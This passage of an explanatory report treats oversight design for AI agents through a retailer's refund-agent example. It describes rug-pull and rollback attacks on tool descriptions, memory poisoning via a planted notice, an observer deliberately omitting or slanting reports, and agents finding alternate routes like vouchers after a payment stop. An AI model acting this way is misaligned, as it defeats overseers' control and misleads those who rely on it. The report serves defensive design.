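| Defence | Successful rug pulls out of 10 | Successful rollbacks out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 5 | 10 |
| Signed memory entries | 10 | 10 |
| Consistency check on memories by a language model | 10 | 7 |
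| Stored hashes of approved tool descriptions | 0 | 10 |
| Checks on where a plan sends information | 0 | 10 |
| Filtering of instructions out of tool results | 8 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | 0 | 0 |

Signed entries and stored hashes failed against the rollback because the attacker restored the old signatures and hashes along with the old files. The sample is small and uses one language model, but this explanation does not depend on it. The retailer should therefore keep the current release number and hash on a separate machine, outside the backups an attacker could restore.

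The guard also has to check the bytes that the agent uses. The original software did other work between inspecting a request to the model and sending it. In four tests, Jin and colleagues changed a tool during that gap, and the unapproved version went out every time. After they added a final check at the moment of sending, no unapproved version went out.

ElephantAgent allows legitimate edits by having the user approve a change to one named component, with its exact content before and after. The retailer's manifest similarly specifies its base and result. The checks made coding tasks take 2 to 7 per cent longer, after the researchers adjusted for differences in the model's own speed. But an attacker who cuts the connection to the ledger can stop the agent altogether, which for the retailer would leave 10,000 customers a day waiting.

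### Several signers

If one manager's signature is enough, a thief who steals her key can approve anything. Assume that each key has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year. If the keys are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least two of three is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 per cent

The first term covers the three ways of compromising exactly two keys, and the second covers all three keys. The risk is about a seventeenth of the risk with a single key. Requiring all three signatures would reduce it further but cause delays. If each signer is away 10 per cent of the time, the rules compare as follows:

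| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can approve a change | Chance that the honest signers cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 27% |

The 0.12 per cent figure is far too low if one event can compromise several keys. Suppose all three keys are in the same online key service, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone breaks into it. The total risk is then about 1.1 per cent, over nine times as high. The same problem arises if one administrator manages all three laptops, or if the finance director signs whatever the operations manager forwards. Keys also do not protect against a shared mistake, since two honest managers who read the same faulty test record may both approve a bad change.

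*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) includes part of this in its approval rule. A register records who ultimately controls each certifier, and a certifier under the same control as the proposer does not count, whatever its name. The rule depends on the register being accurate and cannot detect a hidden arrangement between people.

Keeping the private key on separate hardware also helps protect it. In Metere's system, a device signs hashes on request and never releases the key, so a thief cannot copy it. Someone who has taken over the computer might still be able to request signatures, so each signer should have to press a button on the device before it signs.

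People leave and keys get stolen, so the list of signers has to change. Sigstore explains that in The Update Framework, a quorum of root keys signs the list of keys for every other role. Three directors of the retailer could keep root keys offline and use them only to appoint or remove signers. When someone revokes a key, *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* keeps earlier signatures valid but flags them, and rejects later ones. This preserves the history, but if a thief stole the key on Monday and the retailer revoked it on Friday, any approvals forged in between stay valid until someone reviews them. A thief could also backdate a signature, so the signing time should come from a log that the signers do not control.

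*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) applies the separation of reading and writing to the human overseers. It proposes an economy of agents with different owners, in which human adjudicators settle disputes and can freeze an agent. Logging in gives an adjudicator read-only views, and every binding action needs a signature with the adjudicator's private key, so someone who steals a logged-in session can only read. A decision needs at least five adjudicators, and nobody may judge a case that involves their own agent.

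Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough adjudicators would cost 67 to 80 per cent of the value at stake, which deters only attackers who expect to gain less than that. They plan an experiment with up to 1,000 agents but had not yet chosen the main language model, so the design remains untested. The retailer could still adopt the login rule easily, by giving managers a dashboard with no button for changing the threshold.

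### Approvals that run out

The manifest's review date limits how long 0.6 can stay in force without another review. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose such a limit for a much larger system, in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip would enforce international rules on the chip's use. The approvers, probably major states, would all have to sign each update to the rules. Each update would expire after a set period, such as three months, and a chip without a newer one would lock down.

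The limit keeps everyone up to date, but it also lets any approver shut down the whole system by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. But an approver might then publicly sign stricter rules while secretly helping to extend the old ones for its own data centres. One remedy is to keep each signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting updates, though the details need more research. Another suggestion is to fall back on restrictive baseline rules when an update expires, but this would be technically hard to build at first.

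The retailer has to decide in advance what happens on 1 June if nobody has renewed the approval. Stopping the agent would halt all refunds. Returning automatically to 0.7 would let the agent decide 400 more doubtful requests a day. The better default here is to keep 0.6, alert the directors and block all further changes until someone has done the review. For a change that loosened a control, such as a higher payment limit, the old value would be the safer default.

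### Going back to 0.7

If the new threshold turns out badly, the retailer will want to roll it back. The loader rejects release 41 if someone presents it again, because an attacker could do the same. The retailer therefore restores the old parameters by issuing release 43, which has new signatures, release 42 as its base and the same result hash as release 41.

The signers can prepare this reversal when they approve the change, so the employee on duty can install it at night. The prepared manifest works only while release 42 is in force, because the base hash has to match. After any other change, the signers must prepare a new one. An emergency stop is a separate control that halts the agent without choosing new parameters.

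Reinstalling the old parameters doesn't undo decisions made in the meantime. If the retailer goes back after two weeks, staff will have decided 5,600 requests that the agent would otherwise have decided. If they wrongly refused customers as often as in the test, about 65 people will still be owed money. *AESP* has the same limit, since an owner can freeze an agent at any time but the freeze does not recall transactions. The retailer should store the release number with every decision so that it can find those 5,600 requests and review the refusals.

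Memories also survive a reversal. If the agent has saved the staff's refusals as precedents, it will keep using them at 0.7, much as the decisive answers in Tallam's experiment continued after the self-description was restored. ElephantAgent can restore memory together with instructions. In ten trials, Jin and colleagues planted a malicious notice in a web service's reply, and the agent saved it as usual. Each time, a language model read the verified history and correctly identified the step where the notice entered, and the system returned to the step before it. The system also raised no false alarms in ten clean sessions.

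Such a recovery discards everything the agent saved after the chosen point, including legitimate updates, which the user then has to add again. Losing two weeks of customer notes may be too much, so the retailer could instead mark each note with the release in force at the time and review only the notes based on refusals. ElephantAgent's checks also don't cover files outside its protected state. When the researchers put the notice in an ordinary working file, every check passed in all ten trials, and the agent read the notice.

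Copies are the hardest to recall. By the time of the reversal, another team may have copied release 42 to a second agent or used two weeks of its traces to train a successor. Installing release 43 on the original agent does not change the second agent or the successor.

### Replacing and copying an agent without copying its budget

In a paper published in October 2026, Zhu and Wang discuss the authority of such copies. They start with an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two modified successors. Each successor passes its own review and receives the agent's permissions, so together they can spend 200. The reviewers made no mistake about either successor, because the problem appears only when the two spending limits are added together.

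Their solution is a ledger outside the agents and a broker, a program that every payment has to pass through. The ledger treats each installation as a new *generation* with its own number, even if its files are identical to those of an earlier one. At every moment,

amount already spent + amounts that all active generations may still spend ≤ original grant

Suppose the refund agents may pay out 400,000 euros in a day, and the current one has paid 300,000 by six in the evening. The ledger then handles changes as follows:

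- In a replacement, the ledger retires the old generation and activates the new one in a single step, with at most 100,000 euros left to spend. If it took two steps, a crash in between could leave both able to pay.
- In a fork, which splits one agent into several, the ledger retires the original, and the copies share the 100,000 euros, for example 60,000 and 40,000.
- In a rollback, the old files return as a new generation that needs fresh evidence and approval. The 300,000 euros remain spent, whereas restoring a backup with its counter at zero would have allowed another 400,000.
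- When someone revokes a generation's authority, the broker refuses new payments from every generation descended from it, including a copy that was offline at the time.

Zhu and Wang prove that these rules hold under ten assumptions, among them that every relevant action goes through the broker and that nobody can forge or rewrite the ledger's records. They then tested a prototype on 32 cases, of which it should allow 14 and refuse 18. They compared it with simplified versions of four other rules:

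| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Permission lasts as long as the session | 14 |
| Any change to the files ends the permission | 18 |
| Each new generation must stay within its parent's limit | 29 |
| Revoking a permission also revokes those passed on from it | 23 |
| Zhu and Wang's full set | 32 |

The session rule allowed everything, and the rule about changed files refused everything. The limit on each generation made only three errors, but one was the case where two copies each receive the full budget.

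The researchers sent 32 cases through each of two interfaces, and the prototype made the same decisions through both, all 64 of them correct. A separately written checking program accepted all 64 records. It also rejected all 28 records that the researchers had falsified, even though they had recalculated the enclosing hashes to make the records look intact. The researchers then crashed the prototype at 16 points during a replacement. It recovered to the complete old state 12 times and the complete new state 4 times, always with exactly one generation active.

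These results show that the prototype follows its design, but not how often real agents would run into such problems, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases, the correct answers and the simplified systems used for comparison. The prototype also does not verify real signatures or callers' identities, so the retailer would have to add both checks. In one test with outside software, the researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tool to make a single change that they had written themselves. The broker accepted the new version and refused the old one, but the researchers did not run the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-improvement process.

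The retailer can use the broker to block payments by the second team's copy of release 42 without having to find the copy. Once the retailer revokes that generation's authority, the copy's next payment fails. The broker cannot stop the copy if it only emails recommendations to staff, because it then makes no payments.

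## What the separation gives oversight and what it costs

The retailer now has a nightly copy of its traces, a statistical test, a loader, three signing keys and a ledger, all to control one number in a settings file. Whether that is sensible depends on what overseers gain from it. The case for the separation rests on four premises, each of which faces a serious objection.

### The case, premise by premise

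A read-only observer cannot alter the traces it reports on. If it reports that the agent paid 20 undeserved refunds on Monday, a manager can look up those 20 requests in the same copy of the traces. The observer can still misreport. The manager would probably notice if it gave a false reason for a refund, but not if it left out a bad refund, because nothing in the report would point to it. To test for omissions, an engineer can add 20 invented bad refunds to the observer's copy and count how many it reports. An observer that skips one bad refund in ten has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of missing at least one. An observer that deliberately omits cases might recognise the invented ones and report them, so staff should also check some real refunds by hand.

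The second premise is that a single channel for changes makes every change attributable. This fails if another route exists, and the AuthorityLens measurements show how easily a designer can overlook one. The loader's hash comparison would show that somebody had changed the threshold by another route, but not who. The comparison does not cover the agent's notes about customers, so a change that arrives through them or through a feedback path stays unattributed.

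A faulty observer, or one that an attacker has taken over, also does less damage if it can't write. With write access, it could raise the threshold to 1.0 overnight, and almost no requests would reach the staff. Under the contract, it can only submit one proposal a week. It can still mislead the managers who decide, for instance by attaching 50 genuine but untypical requests and a persuasive explanation. This doesn't affect the gate's test, which uses its own cases, but it can affect managers who rely on the observer's estimate of how many bad refunds the change would stop, so someone else should produce that estimate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that a reviewer should not benefit from the output being approved. A manager whose bonus depends on paying fewer refunds should therefore not sign.

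The last premise is that separate components fail independently. Suppose the observer misses one bad refund in ten. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it catches 18 of the 20 undeserved refunds the agent pays each day. But an observer built on the same language model may accept the same forged receipts as the agent. If it misses 80 per cent of those 20 refunds, it catches only 4. Two different models trained on the same past decisions could also make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on a safety design for autonomous systems, notes that duplicating a component gives little protection against such shared faults, and favours components that work in different ways. For the retailer, that could mean checking refunds against the carrier's records.

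### Watching does not stop harm

Even if all four premises hold, a read-only observer cannot block a single bad refund. This is the strongest objection to the separation. Suppose the observer had a live feed and noticed a fault immediately, but a person took 30 minutes to respond. If requests arrive evenly through the day, the agent would handle

10,000 × 30 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 208

more requests in the meantime. With the usual 20 undeserved refunds a day, those 208 requests would include 0.4 of one, at a cost of about 17 euros. If the fault made the agent pay 50 euros on every request, the cost could reach 10,400 euros. The retailer's actual observer reads only the nightly copy, so the delay could be about a day longer.

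*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which watching was not enough. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and ordered him by radio, three times, to recover. But the instructor could not control the student's aircraft, and the only person who could act on his warning was unconscious. An automatic system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

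### A stop with one narrow power

The usual answer to the objection is a separate stop channel. Auto GCAS is an example of *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor checks a system as it runs and a backup takes over when the system is about to break a safety rule. Many such systems follow the *Simplex architecture*, which has three main parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified
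- a simple backup controller that engineers trust
- a monitor that decides when to switch to the backup

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex to test new controllers safely and to update control software while it runs. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates Simplex to about 20 years earlier and describes engineers certifying only the backup and the switching module in advance. Aviation now has a standard for the general approach, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for unmanned aircraft. In the ASTM standard, the monitor disengages the complex function and starts a recovery if it finds that the function is driving the aircraft into an unsafe state.

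*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) applies Simplex to vehicles and drones that use large AI models. The paper describes Simplex as separating capability from authority, because the AI controller proposes what to do but keeps control only while the monitor's conditions hold. The monitor can intervene by switching control to the backup or by *shielding*, which blocks or alters one action and leaves the main controller in charge.

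The retailer's stop could be a small program in front of the payment service, separate from the observer. It can only switch to a backup that holds all refunds for the staff. It cannot approve a refund, single out a customer or change a parameter. The observer stays read-only, and the designer declares the stop as a separate write path.

The switching rule has to allow for what is already in motion. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule at present from the smaller set of states in which the backup can still prevent a breach. A car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer save it. Refunds already on their way to the bank create the same problem. Suppose the agent normally pays 2,000 euros every ten minutes and the retailer sets a limit of 3,000. The program releases a refund only if

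paid in the last ten minutes + sent but not yet paid + this refund ≤ 3,000 euros

An agent that paid 50 euros on every request would reach the limit after 60 requests, in about nine minutes, and trigger the stop without anyone having to notice. The usual 20 undeserved refunds a day would never trigger it, because they add less than 6 euros to an average ten-minute total. The stop protects against sudden, large failures, but the retailer still needs the observer and the gate for slow losses.

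False alarms can lead people to disable an automatic stop. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then used the results to set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The retailer's staff would disable a stop that halted refunds every busy Saturday, so the limit should follow the normal pattern for each day and hour.

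The designer must also decide how the agent restarts. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, whereas a *latched* one waits for a further condition, such as a person's approval. The retailer should use a latch, because holding refunds lowers the ten-minute total without fixing whatever made it rise.

### What the stop adds to the attack surface

Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and places to attack. At the retailer, an attacker could trigger the stop by filing many large claims within ten minutes. Every half hour of stoppage would keep about 208 customers waiting. An attacker could also prevent a stop by falsifying the payment totals or cutting the program's connection to them.

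Auto GCAS does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation system could make it roll upside down and pull towards the ground. The retailer should do the opposite and hold refunds if the totals stop arriving, since a late refund does less harm than an uncontrolled one. But anyone who cuts the connection can then halt refunds.

The ability to stop the agent could also give the program more influence than its designer intended. If the program could stop and restart the agent every minute, someone who had taken over the program could send 1,440 yes-or-no signals a day, enough to hold refunds whenever customers of a particular brand applied. If only a person can restart the agent after a stop, the program can send one signal per restart.

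Blocking payments may not stop the refund agent from giving away money. Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop* that a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. If the refund agent can also issue vouchers, it may offer those when payments fail, so the stop has to cover every tool the agent can use to give away money.

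People also need to know who may use the stop and when. Perez describes a February 2026 accident near Boston in which a man was caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, but Perez argues that it leaves open who may stop a system, on what evidence and in what circumstances.

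Perez also examined 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm and found that the AI was not stopped in about 80 per cent of them. In most of the incidents with agents where a stop had been possible, the technical means to carry it out were missing. Two language models classified the incidents. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how often stopping fails, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out those that an early stop prevented. The retailer might let any employee on duty stop the agent, but let only the operations manager restart it.

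### A monitor that the agent ignored

Another objection is that separation wastes findings the agent could use immediately. Xie's *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (April 2026) tested a related idea on small simulated agents that had to find food and avoid predators. Each agent had three self-monitoring modules. One estimated the agent's confidence and surprise, one predicted its internal state five steps ahead, and one produced a sense of elapsed time that adjusted how much it valued later rewards. Xie trained each version with 20 different random seeds and measured the food eaten per death.

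At first, the agent received the modules' outputs as optional extra inputs and ignored them. The outputs were nearly constant. In one run that Xie examined closely, the confidence estimate stayed at about 0.47, and its standard deviation did not exceed 0.0051 in any run. Even when Xie shifted the confidence signal by 0.5, the agent's choices hardly changed.

Xie then built the modules into the decision process. Confidence now determined how much the agent explored, surprise triggered an exchange of information between its fast and slow layers, and the predictions influenced its choice of action. The table gives the results after 50,000 steps in a harder environment, with poisonous food and predators whose behaviour changed.

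| Version | Food eaten per death |
|---|---|
| Modules as optional inputs | 0.90 |
| Modules built into decisions | 1.08 |
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 |
| Larger agent without self-monitoring | 1.18 |

The integrated version did better than the one with optional inputs, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The integrated version was not reliably better than having no self-monitoring (p = 0.67).

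These scores measure the benefit to the agent's own performance. Xie did not test whether an overseer could use the modules to catch mistakes, so the results are not evidence against a separate observer. An overseer may prefer an agent that ignores its monitor, since ignoring it is close to noninterference. But a confidence reading stuck at 0.47 is no more useful to an overseer than to the agent. Training the modules also changed the network they shared with the agent, so they were not fully separate from it.

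No published experiment appears to have run the same agent with separated and unseparated designs and compared what overseers catch. The Self-Healing Harness comes closest to testing the gate, but it lacks a comparison run in which every rule took effect immediately. The retailer could run a small experiment itself by planting the same ten faults in two copies of the agent and letting the observer edit one copy but only propose changes to the other. It could then compare how many faults the staff find and how long they take to trace each change.

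### The price of slower changes

Lowering the threshold to 0.6 was worth a net 200 euros a day, so delaying it 13 days for the test cost 2,600 euros. The test also took 563 hours of work, since staff decided 2,600 copied requests at three minutes each and a supervisor checked 5,200 decisions at five minutes each. At 30 euros an hour, that work cost 16,900 euros. Recovering this amount at 200 euros a day takes about 85 days, which is the time from 8 March, the last day for installing release 42, to its review on 1 June.

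If the observer had been wrong and the new threshold had stopped no bad refunds, an untested change would also have wasted 600 euros a day on extra staff time, or 18,000 euros if nobody noticed for a month. Even so, the test would pay for itself only if observers were wrong in about 95 per cent of cases. This calculation leaves out the risk that staff might wrongly refuse honest customers, which was the reason for such a large test.

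The retailer can keep the separation and reduce the testing. For a small, reversible change, it might check a few hundred cases, have the managers sign, and review the results after two weeks. This would raise the risk of adopting a bad change, but the observer would still have no write access and someone would still have to approve every change.

A stop channel can also speed up some changes. ASTM lists easier upgrades after certification among the benefits of run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the safety verification. A payout stop could let the retailer test changes faster if their worst effect would be overspending. The stop would not help with a change that made the agent refuse honest customers, because wrongful refusals reduce payouts.

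### Approval by habit

A manager who signs without reading adds delay and no protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts from its coding agent. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

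Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. A full comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that each side blocked. Other evidence also suggests that habitual approval is a problem. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files, mostly because users had chosen to approve everything automatically. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Perplexity and Anthropic both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

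The retailer's signers see at most one proposal a week, which is more like reviewing a plan than answering prompts. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 per cent of plans but 3 per cent of prompts. People may examine larger, rarer decisions more carefully, although plans may also contain more to object to.

The staff who handle escalated requests are more likely to tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and argues that asking a person more often can make the outcome worse. Suppose a threshold of 0.7 sends the staff 300 requests a day, of which 30 are undeserved, and they catch 27 of those. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 adds 400 requests a day, of which 20 are undeserved. If fatigue then lowers the staff's success rate below 54 per cent, they catch fewer than 27 of the 50 undeserved requests.

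*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and auditing their decisions. The retailer could also test every few months whether the signers refuse a deliberately bad proposal, using one that the loader would reject even if they signed it.

### False assurance

People can feel in control while approving actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Some participants approved or refused each action, others decided only on actions that a model referred to them, and the rest wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

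| Design | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 60% |
| Review by a model first | 54% |
| Standing rules | 40% |

The people with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. All three groups reported a high level of control, with no reliable difference between them. The groups may not have been fully comparable, because Yan recruited extra people for the standing rules after the initial random assignment.

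The separation could give the retailer's managers the same false confidence. An observer can be labelled read-only and still have another way to intervene, and a proposal can have valid signatures even if the signers didn't read it. If the managers cancel the monthly hand check of 500 refunds because the system seems secure, they lose a measure that does not depend on the observer. They should judge the separation by results, such as how many planted cases the observer reports and how many bad proposals the signers refuse.

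### Where it is worth the cost

Hobbs and colleagues give two tests for whether run-time assurance is worthwhile, and both also apply to separating observation from intervention. The extra machinery is unnecessary if a simple design can do the job or if engineers can test the main system exhaustively. It may also be unnecessary if a failure would not be critical. For an agent, the designer should also ask how many decisions a bad change would affect before anyone noticed, and whether the retailer could undo them.

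| System | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| A writing assistant whose user reads every draft before sending it | The user edits the instructions, and the software keeps earlier versions |
| A fixed set of refund rules with no language model | Ordinary tests before each change |
| An agent that sorts complaints into folders | A read-only account for the observer, a log of changes and one person's approval |
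| The refund agent | The full contract, a gate with tests in proportion to the change, and a payout stop |
| An agent that controls fast machinery | The full contract, a gate, and a backup that acts without waiting for a person |

A separate account and a nightly copy are cheap, so even the agent that sorts complaints should have them. Most of the expense comes from testing proposals and finding independent people to approve them. A company with one engineer can't separate the proposer from the approver, and making that engineer sign twice would only look like a control. It would do better to keep old versions of its settings, cap the agent's payouts and use the remaining time to check refunds by hand.
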